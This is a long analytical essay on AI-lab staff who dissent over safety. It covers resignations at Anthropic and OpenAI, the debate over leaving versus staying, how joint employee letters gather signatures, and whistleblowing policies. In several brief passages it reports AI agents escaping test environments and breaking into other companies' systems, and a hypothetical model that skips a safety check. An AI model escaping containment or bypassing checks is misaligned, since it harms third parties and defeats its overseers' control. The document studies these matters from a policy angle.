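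It would have been hard to investigate, however. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would under pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, objected that Coxon had revealed no non-public information and no specific wrongdoing. That is a fair description of the post, but it doesn't make Coxon wrong, because someone who thinks the whole industry is heading for disaster may have no particular document to leak.

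Two current colleagues publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that staff really do believe AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Nolan. Their support made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as one disaffected junior employee.

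They didn't endorse everything he said, though. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger* also quotes him as saying the risk from present models is low. Hubinger's post did not agree that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly or that its current model was about to cause a catastrophe.

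Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, nearly nineteen times as many as Leike's. When Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a warning that the world was "in peril", his post got about one million. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) thinks timing explains much of the difference, because the American public had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true and false warnings equally easily, so the number of views is weak evidence of whether Coxon was right.

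Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

Changes in the companies' conduct are harder to trace to Coxon. Before he resigned, both companies had paused some evaluations after their models broke out of test environments, according to PBS. Later in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down and offered to let outside evaluators check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reported that Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei about slowing down.

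Coxon may have helped to bring this about, but so may the escapes, the July letter from staff across the industry and growing public hostility. We can't separate their effects without knowing what Amodei was planning before 8 September. Coxon's minimum request was also more specific, that the leading companies agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. An executive's call for everyone to slow down is not yet such an agreement.

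### Robinson's essay

David Robinson had worked much closer to release decisions. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express. He then resigned, and on 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, sees what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. A serious argument for this approach is that millions of users will find faults that a few hundred testers miss. But the approach depends on each failure being small enough to recover from. Robinson argued that failures become more dangerous as models become more capable, and that the time for trial and error was over.

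Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes the two changes Robinson asked for. He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and he wanted nobody to build significantly more capable systems until there is a science that ensures such systems make safe choices when people aren't looking. The second request is much harder to grant, because nobody knows how long that science would take. It resembles the demand for proof of safety in the angry version of the researcher's memo, but Robinson was addressing the public and had already given up on persuading his managers.

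Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as calling his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, and he did not accuse them of bad faith. His explanation is closer to normalization of deviance than to suppression, in that people who have succeeded by fixing problems as they arise expect to fix the next one too.

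OpenAI replied that it was working with more external evaluators, improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training, and pausing training or holding back models when necessary. It had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra a few days before the essay appeared. That decision put safety first and counts somewhat against Robinson's account of the culture, but the essay can't have caused it. In its reply, OpenAI also described new safeguards but did not accept that it should stop relying on trial and error.

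### The argument over leaving

Five days after Robinson's essay came out, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, appealed to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of getting the next model out more easily. He admits that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and asks others to consider whether they are doing the same.

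Bengio offers dissenters an alternative to the labs at LawZero, a non-profit he founded to try to build AI that won't scheme against people. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in recruiting dissenters, and he is open about it. He also concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public.

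The main argument for staying is that less conscientious people would replace those who leave. Many safety researchers at AI companies believe this, according to Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Hirschman had a related worry about exit, that those who leave may be the ones whose voice mattered most.

One departure may make the next more likely by leaving the remaining staff with fewer allies, and OpenAI's experience in 2024 gives this some support. After Sutskever and Leike left, at least eight more researchers followed within a few months, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who left later, cited a change in the culture after key people had gone, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*.

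Employees can also speak out without resigning. Neel Nanda signed the Right to Warn letter while at Google DeepMind and still works there.

Much of the disagreement depends on who, if anyone, would replace the person who leaves. Suppose a safety researcher finds four serious faults a year that the company then fixes. If her replacement would find three, one more fault a year goes unfixed after she leaves. If the company leaves her post empty, which is more likely when ten people leave together, four more go unfixed. But her presence may also reassure customers and recruits, helping the company build dangerous models sooner. If that effect is large enough, she could do more harm by staying than the four faults would have done. Bengio's advice makes most sense if the effect is often that large, and staying makes most sense if it is small.

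The argument for staying to keep one's influence is much weaker for someone in Coxon's position. He was building more capable models, had been at the company for four months and had little say over its safety decisions. When he left, the company lost some skill in pretraining, which someone who wants a slower AI race would hope for.

Staff can also misjudge their own influence. A safety researcher who is unsure whether to stay could try to name one decision in the past year that would have gone differently without her, then ask a colleague whether he agrees. If neither can think of one, she is staying for influence she hopes to have later. That can be a good reason for a new employee, but it becomes weaker with each year at the lab.

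Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team around the end of August to join METR, an outside evaluator, because he doubts that governments will have the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening. He can still use what he knows about how these companies work, but he loses daily contact with the people who make decisions, and an outside evaluator can see only what a company agrees to show.

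Resigning immediately would probably be a mistake for the researcher whose model launches in two weeks. She would lose access to the model before anyone had counted how often it skips the check, and her confidentiality agreement might stop her from describing what she saw. If she does resign, she should first make sure a colleague has the records and intends to finish the test.

### Evidence that would settle it

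Poulson's resignation is probably the best evidence that leaving can change a product. He spent about a month asking for explanations inside Google before he resigned in 2018, and the company later dropped the search engine. But colleagues who had stayed were protesting at the same time, so the case also supports staying to protest. A public departure may work best when people inside are ready to press the same point.

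Employees who stay and raise concerns internally don't always prevent incidents either. According to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI employees had raised concerns with executives about security and monitoring before some of the company's AI agents escaped from their test environments. We don't know how many other escapes such warnings prevented, because a company has little reason to announce an incident that didn't happen.

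A better test would use the same method as the study of eminent scientists who died. Some safety researchers leave for reasons unrelated to their concerns, such as illness or a partner's new job. Someone with access to company records could compare their teams with similar teams that lost nobody, and count how many concerns each team raised over the following year, how many the company investigated and how many changed a release. If the numbers fell sharply after a departure and stayed low, that would be strong evidence for staying. If they recovered within a few months, the person was easier to replace than they had thought.

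Ordinary resignations would be misleading evidence of how a departure affects a team's safety concerns. People often resign because managers have stopped listening to their team, so managers would probably neglect the team's concerns afterwards even if the departure made no difference.

To test whether leaving helps, someone would need a list of everyone who left over safety, including those who said nothing in public, and what each had asked the company to change. After two years, they could check how many of those changes had happened and compare the result with similar requests from people who stayed. By this measure, Kokotajlo would count as a success on his exit agreement and, so far, a failure on the pace of AI development. Coxon's 115 million views wouldn't count, because they aren't a change the company made.

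## Joint statements by AI lab employees

Jacob Coxon said his colleagues at Anthropic broadly agreed with him that the industry was taking serious risks, yet he resigned alone. A joint statement spreads the risk of speaking out over many people and is hard for managers to dismiss as one person's grievance, but it is difficult to get the first few people to sign.

### Why people who agree may all stay silent

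In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of riots, strikes and other collective action. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anyone, while someone with a threshold of 5 waits for five others.

Ten employees who all think their company should delay a new model may differ in how many colleagues must sign a public letter before they will. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the person with a threshold of 0 signs first, that signature is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have signed.

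If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same, the first person still signs, but nobody else will join a letter with only one name on it.

The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but a manager would see a unanimous staff in the first case and a lone eccentric in the second. The number of signatures can therefore be a very poor guide to how many people agree.

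The economist Timur Kuran studied a related problem he called preference falsification, in which people publicly express a view they don't hold because of social pressure. He argued that the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone because people who hid their discontent couldn't see how many others were hiding theirs. Preference falsification can also make support for a letter look stronger than it is, since someone who disagrees with the letter may sign it once nearly all their colleagues have.

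### Collecting names before publishing any

An organiser can overcome the gap in the thresholds by collecting signatures privately and promising to publish them only if enough people agree. If the organiser sets the minimum at three names for the group that produced one signature, the person with a threshold of 0 agrees, and so do the two people with a threshold of 2, since each would appear beside two others. Once those three names are public, the person with a threshold of 3 adds hers, and the rest follow one at a time.

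If the letter needed only two names to be published, only the first person would agree to sign, so it would never appear. If it needed ten, everyone would agree, but one colleague changing his mind could stop publication. The organiser can't see anyone's threshold, so it is safer to ask each person privately how many other names they would need, then publish the longest list that gives everyone on it at least that many.

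Employees who agree to sign have to trust the organiser, who holds a list of would-be dissenters that their employer might want to see. They should agree beforehand on when the organiser will delete the list. If the organiser is trustworthy, a failed attempt to organise a statement does little harm, because nobody else learns who agreed to sign.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement about slowing AI development, seems to have gathered most of its signatures before any were published. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, write that Bloomberg reported staff were circulating the petition before it was public. It had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared. People could sign anonymously, and 267 did, according to a copy of the list saved by GitHub user akrolsmir (2026).

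The researcher with eleven records could use the same method on a small scale by asking five colleagues separately whether they would sign a request for a three-day delay if at least two others did.

### Four joint actions compared

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In spring 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw from the project and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But the contract was small for Google, and the company dropped the weapons pledge in 2025.

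The letter that OpenAI's staff wrote in November 2023 had far more effect. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company had removed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that staff also had a financial reason to sign, because their shares could be worth millions if OpenAI carried on as a commercial start-up.

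Ilya Sutskever signed the letter although he had initially backed Altman's removal. He may have changed his mind, but once nine in ten people have signed, the rest have a strong reason to join them whatever they think. The board had not named a specific safety problem as its reason for removing Altman, but its job was to put the non-profit's mission ahead of profit, and the employees defeated the board.

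The June 2024 open letter Right to Warn had 13 signers, including 11 current or former OpenAI employees and two people who had worked at Google DeepMind. The signers asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prevent people from criticizing them over risks, to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Neel Nanda was the only current employee of any AI company to give his name.

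Platformer complained that the signers said little about what safe development would look like in practice. The signers had written in their letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more. OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was important and that it had an anonymous hotline.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | OpenAI staff, 2023 | Right to Warn, 2024 | Pacing the Frontier, 2026 |
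|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Leave a military project | Reinstate Altman, and the board resigns | Freedom to raise concerns about risk | Develop tools for slowing AI |
| Signers | Over 3,000 | Over 700 of about 770 | 13 | 1,134 at first, over 1,300 later |
| Seniority | Mostly ordinary staff, some senior engineers | Nearly everyone, including top executives | Researchers, many of whom had left | All levels, including a chief executive and several chief scientists |
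| Target | Their employer | Their employer's board | AI companies | The US government |
| Result | Google let the contract end | The board gave in within days | No general agreement to the demands | Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, but the president opposes a slowdown |

The employees at Google and the OpenAI staff of 2023 got most of what they asked for. Each group wanted one specific thing that its target could grant at once, and the company might have lost people it needed if the request had been refused. The number of signatures alone doesn't explain their success, since about 7,000 people signed in support of Timnit Gebru and she did not get her job back.

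A safety dissenter will struggle to repeat the threat OpenAI's staff made to leave for Microsoft. That threat was credible because Microsoft would hire them and because most of them already wanted the same outcome, which also protected their wealth. A demand to delay a profitable model puts employees' wealth at risk by threatening the value of their shares. The four famous letters are also a poor guide to how often joint letters work, because they leave out letters that got little attention.

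### What the signers of Pacing the Frontier wanted

The statement is three short paragraphs long. The signers say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't specify those tools, which might include a way to check from outside whether a data centre is training a new model, or an agreement on who decides when to slow down.

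The signers were not yet asking for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford, who works on policy at the AI Policy Network and had talked to many of them, said they wanted only the option of a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks so many people signed because of this wording. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, he notes that "pace" is milder than "pause" or "shut down", and that the letter never spells out the worst dangers. The letter also mentions work already under way to monitor new models, which he reads as a pitch to the White House. Hospital managers did much the same when they raised issues with their superiors by tying a request to something their bosses already wanted.

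The senior signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signers. Nearly half of the first-day signers worked at Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff signed. These shares are far below the 25% that tipped Centola's groups. But a lab's staff includes recruiters and salespeople who may never have thought about the question, and a chief executive's signature can matter more than several hundred others.

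Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned. Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, signed as well.

### Why they asked no company to slow down alone

The signers wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma. Two labs in this position would be better off if both slowed down, but each gains by racing, regardless of what the other does. An agreement to slow down therefore needs penalties, because either lab would otherwise break it.

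Some of the people involved describe the problem differently, saying they would gladly slow down if they were sure their rivals would too. A company like that resembles an employee with a threshold of 2 or 3, and may need only proof that enough others have slowed down. The difference matters because proof is much easier to provide than penalties that would bind both American and Chinese companies. The signers' request makes sense either way, since penalties also depend on detecting breaches.

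David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, rejects the statement's premise. He argued in September that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that they can slow frontier AI development by slowing their own work, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his post at length and agrees with him that the companies want rules that protect their position. According to Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, some signers had also warned that a pacing system shouldn't favour a few large companies.

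Sacks has a point that two companies can reach an agreement more easily than twenty. But neither can see inside the other's data centres, and competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on limits. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for a waiver from that law in his September essay. Sacks said the companies didn't need one. He also conceded that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement, which is much of what the companies are worried about.

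### A statement published a week after an incident

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. The joint statement came out a week later, on 28 July. The incident probably made people more willing to sign, and it gave journalists a reason to take an interest.

The concern didn't start with the incident, though. Anthropic had called in June for a way to coordinate a pause, and the statement is about automated research rather than escapes. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a non-profit, told Nolan he thought many signers felt a general unease with several causes. The incident may have helped in the same way that new events revived rejected ideas in the healthcare team. In Granovetter's terms, it could have lowered many people's thresholds slightly at once, which is enough to close a gap that had stopped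 earlier attempts.

### What governments and companies have done since

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement immediately, and Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. On 3 September, five state legislators behind AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California urged the labs not to wait for the federal government. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked the labs to negotiate a pacing framework at once and let third parties verify it.

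Nine days later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Within hours, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed versions of his call.

President Trump refused, calling the executives' fears "a hoax" and saying the United States had to stay ahead of China, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The signers had asked only for the tools, but Trump, the statement's actual target, has rejected their purpose.

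The companies have gone further than the federal government, but their actions have been inconsistent. In early November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Later that month, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published a record of improvements in its models' basic training and proposed using such figures to measure the pace of progress.

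On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen its safeguards. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety, security and related work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass people.

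Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a critical personal blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying the training by more than a month, and it kept releasing products in the meantime. The blogger accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

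If the delay is real, it counts somewhat against the signers' argument, since a company under intense competitive pressure slowed down alone. But six weeks is short, and Anthropic didn't stop its smaller research projects. The delay would show that a leading lab can be a little cautious without an agreement, but not what would happen if the lab had to wait a year while its rivals caught up.

We also can't conclude that the statement caused the delay. Amodei held these views before he signed, and the delay, like his September essay, could have had other causes.

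### Whether a cheap signature is worth anything

A petition that company leaders can sign may require little of them. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. The petition would cost the companies no revenue unless a government acted, and it did not identify anything that any signer's employer was doing wrong. Some signers may have been dissenters, but they and their managers agreed on this text.

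A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they pressure management, as in 2023, and that this one would fail because it was aimed at changing government policy. The reader compared it to physicists' petitions against nuclear weapons. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed and wrote that officials can point to such statements to defend acting on issues they don't feel able to judge themselves.

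John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A widely held belief becomes common knowledge only when each person knows that the others hold it, and that the others know this too. The nine silent employees in Granovetter's example all agreed that the model should wait, but none could rely on the rest. Even a signature that requires little of the signer can help show people what others believe, as long as people mostly sign what they believe.

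The critics seem right that the signatures were weak evidence of what the leaders would give up, but Schulman also seems right that the signatures made the concern easier to discuss. An OpenAI engineer who worries about automated research can now point out that the company's chief scientist has signed a warning about it, though she would still need separate evidence to delay a particular model. Schulman went further than the statement, adding that labs should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

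### The debate over speaking publicly

Less than a year before the statement, people inside and outside the labs argued online about whether safety staff should say such things in public. Bagiński and Buteau argued in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that lab employees who would prefer a ban on superhuman AI to the current race should say so openly. The longest exchange in the comments was between Nanda and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had co-written a book calling for a global halt.

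Nanda thought a ban was politically unrealistic and might be badly implemented. He expected that if he called for one publicly, either nobody would notice or he would annoy his colleagues and lose influence inside the lab. He didn't expect companies to fire people for it, because that would create martyrs. But he worried that senior figures would come to see safety researchers in general as radical troublemakers and stop listening to their technical proposals.

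Soares replied that outsiders, including elected officials he had spoken to, look to the labs to judge whether the danger is real. When lab employees stay quiet or sound cheerful, officials assume things are under control. He accepted that an individual might do more good by keeping quiet, but thought it would be very bad if everyone at the labs reasoned that way.

Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, said he used to agree with Nanda but now agreed with Soares. In his view, almost all people who worry about bad publicity are reacting to each other rather than acting on their own opinion of what was said. If so, people who influence the company only in private leave that fear in place and may even reinforce it. He recalled being afraid to speak publicly at OpenAI even when he hardly cared whether he stayed there.

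Ngo's account is close to preference falsification, and like the idea of hidden agreement in the experiments on minorities, it can explain any amount of silence. Nanda offered a simpler explanation, that many employees disagree. The comments partly supported both. One person at OpenAI opposed a pause but defended colleagues' freedom to call for one. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable thought a global moratorium would be a substantial improvement. That employee described a threshold much like Granovetter's, and would probably quit if large numbers of people at other labs felt the same way, but didn't believe they did.

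The two sides were closer on what to do inside a company. Nanda favoured a widely shared internal memo, or frank comments in channels that the whole company reads. Soares agreed that for a little-known researcher, a brave attempt to change the internal culture is probably better than a public statement. Neither recommended only speaking privately to one manager, because colleagues wouldn't learn that others share their concerns. The researcher with eleven records has little to gain from publicity before her launch, but if company rules allow, she could post the count from her 300 runs where every engineer can see it.

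### More than fifty names

Soares wanted lab employees to say that governments should shut down every lab, including their own. Nanda replied in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, would sign such a statement. Soares conceded that 50 might be hard to reach, but thought even 12 respected people at one lab would make the idea easier to discuss there.

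The number of people who signed the July 2026 statement was more than twenty times Nanda's figure. That doesn't prove him wrong, because people could sign it while opposing any slowdown today, and Nanda signed it himself because he thought it was obviously good to have the option. Mowshowitz thinks many fewer people would have signed if the statement had used the word "stop". Soares called the text "softpedaling", though he was glad it existed. The statement also can't settle whether publicity makes executives resent safety staff, since the executives signed it too.

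A few signers went further in their personal comments, though nobody knows how many others would go as far. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and his colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

Someone could test Nanda's estimate using the method that gets ten hesitant employees to sign. An organiser trusted by staff at several labs could write the stronger statement, collect names privately, and promise to publish them only if there were at least 51. If there were fewer, the organiser could announce the total and delete the list. That result would support Nanda's estimate, and executives would not know which employees to resent.

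## Reporting channels and legal protection

A dissenter who would rather not sign a public letter, or can't find co-signers, can use the company's internal reporting channel. Most large American AI companies now have one, and laws in California and the European Union protect some of the people who use it. Whether a report leads to action depends on who receives it and what the rules require that person to do.

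### One report inside OpenAI

Suppose the researcher with eleven records works at OpenAI, and her lead has refused to delay the launch. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) divides concerns into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally violating the company's AI safety rules. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, third parties or society. Her concern falls under AI safety because nobody has broken a rule.

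If she were reporting a colleague for fraud, an investigator would gather documents and interview people. OpenAI would aim to acknowledge her report within two business days and would normally update her within 30 days. It might also notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations were serious. A safety concern takes a different route:

1. OpenAI encourages her to raise it in ordinary discussions about research and launches, which she has done.
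2. She takes it to Compliance, either directly or through the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports.
3. Compliance reviews it with people who know the subject.
4. They may conclude that the right people have already made the decision, or are making it. Otherwise they can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.
5. Compliance tells her when the review is over.

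OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it, so it could end after the model has launched. She can count on only the first of the four steps of a hearing.

The reviewers mainly ask whether the right decision makers have enough information, which is a narrower question than whether the model is dangerous. She can therefore report that the people approving Tuesday's launch haven't seen the count from her 300 runs. Compliance can check that in an afternoon and send them the count. If she writes instead that the model may be unsafe, Compliance can reply that the executives have already considered safety.

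If they see it and launch anyway, she has no further step inside the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that the policy offers no appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee. An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would get written reasons for a decision and could appeal it. AIWI still considered the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's. It found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations for the previous version, though OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received them.

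The researcher may also report to a government body, such as Congress or the California Attorney General, without telling OpenAI first. She isn't allowed to send the records to a journalist or a friendly professor, because the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to outsiders as misconduct, along with unauthorised use of other communication channels. OpenAI could formally investigate her for either disclosure, though it doesn't promise to formally investigate her concern.

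### Anonymity and leak tracing

Compliance can exchange messages with someone on the Integrity Line without learning who they are, and OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify them. But the content of a report can reveal who wrote it. The researcher's lead has already seen the eleven records, so he would know who had sent them. Anonymity works better when many people have noticed the danger.

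OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) banned staff from trying to identify anyone who had used the reporting line anonymously. In the main text of the 2026 version, OpenAI promises to respect requests for anonymity but no longer includes that ban.

People who talk to journalists have less protection. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT to trace leaks, with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and compared news stories based on leaks with this material. The February 2026 report concerned leaks to the press, not use of the Integrity Line. A company has a legitimate interest in finding someone who gives away its designs, but the same search would also find someone who had leaked evidence of a danger.

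Such a tool could be effective because few people are likely to have opened every document behind a story. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, and a news story draws on three documents that 200 of them have each opened. If the three groups of readers were unrelated, about ten people would have opened any given two of the documents, and probably at most one person besides the source would have opened all three. The list of suspects would be longer in practice, because colleagues on a project read the same things. Still, each extra detail that makes a story more convincing also shortens the list.

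### How the other companies compare

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, scores companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, and gives 0 where it finds no information. The table combines its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) with its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
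|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, winter 2025 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Overall, summer 2026 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Channels and who may use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions on AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

The small differences among the top three don't mean much. OpenAI scored 0 for anonymous reporting with two-way communication, although its policy explicitly provides this and the previous edition gave the company 10. Full marks on that item would raise its average to about 5.6. But OpenAI also received two scores of 10 for deadlines that its policy sets only for misconduct.

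Anthropic scored highest, but AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls its published policy partial because it covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes three internal channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for concerns and suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The researcher's concern would fit the general forum best, so she might have to give her name. Anthropic scored 0 for acknowledging reports within a week and giving feedback within three months.

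Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy beyond Google's code of conduct, so its score rests on the answers it gave in a survey.

Meta improved most. It is writing new rules that will send every report about catastrophic risk to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. A dissenter might hesitate to use a channel that leads to the executive in charge of AI. Meta has obtained an emergency ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. In a 2026 letter to the company, Senator Chuck Grassley relayed an allegation that Meta had fired two anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated with him.

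In July 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no anonymous reporting and that management had to approve any investigation. In the institute's next survey, xAI said it had changed both rules, but it listed only violations of law as covered. Before, it had also included credible safety concerns that broke no policy. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey.

None of the nine companies in the index scored above 0 for measuring outcomes, such as how many reports they received, how quickly they dealt with each one and how many people suffered retaliation for reporting. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of these channels works.

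### What internal reports can achieve

The best-known evidence comes from other industries. Stubben and Welch (2020), summarised in AIWI's *AI Companies*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer government fines and major lawsuits, with less money at stake in them.

This may seem surprising, because a company with more wrongdoing should also have more to report. A likely explanation is that employees report more when they trust the channel, and managers then fix problems before they reach a court. But good management could also explain both the many reports and the few court cases, since employees report more to managers who listen, and those managers may break fewer laws anyway. If so, a badly run company would gain little from installing a hotline. A company with many offices could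 test this by introducing a new reporting system in a randomly chosen half of them.

Fines and lawsuits also measure only illegal conduct, so the study can't show whether a reporting system would have caught a lab lawfully skipping safety checks on a model.

Three quarters of the people who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to raise the problem internally, according to the commission's 2021 report. That suggests most people try reporting internally first, but it can't show how often internal reporting fails, because the figure leaves out everyone who didn't receive an award.

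AIWI also cites research by Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, and others, in which internal whistleblowers made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. This doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting. If 95% of whistleblowers reported internally and both routes were equally risky, internal whistleblowers would make up 95% of retaliation cases.

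### What AI staff know and believe

AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors at leading AI companies, and found that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One person said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers would automatically find out if someone had taken the training on internal whistleblowing.

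AIWI gives no percentages, and people who talk to a whistleblower support group are probably more worried than their colleagues. But their fears match what researchers found in ordinary workplaces, where people stay silent because they fear the consequences and because they expect speaking up to change nothing. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes isolating someone or singling them out, but these are much harder to prove than a dismissal.

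A survey could give a better estimate. In 2026 AIWI invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer anonymous questions about barriers to speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. Coventry University's ethics board approved the questions. AIWI has promised a report but doesn't appear to have published any results yet. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but will make it hard to compare companies.

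In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. In *Call on AI Companies*, the post announcing the campaign, AIWI asks for two levels of openness. At the first, a company publishes its full policy. At the second, it also publishes what happened to the reports it received, how satisfied whistleblowers were and whether they suffered retaliation.

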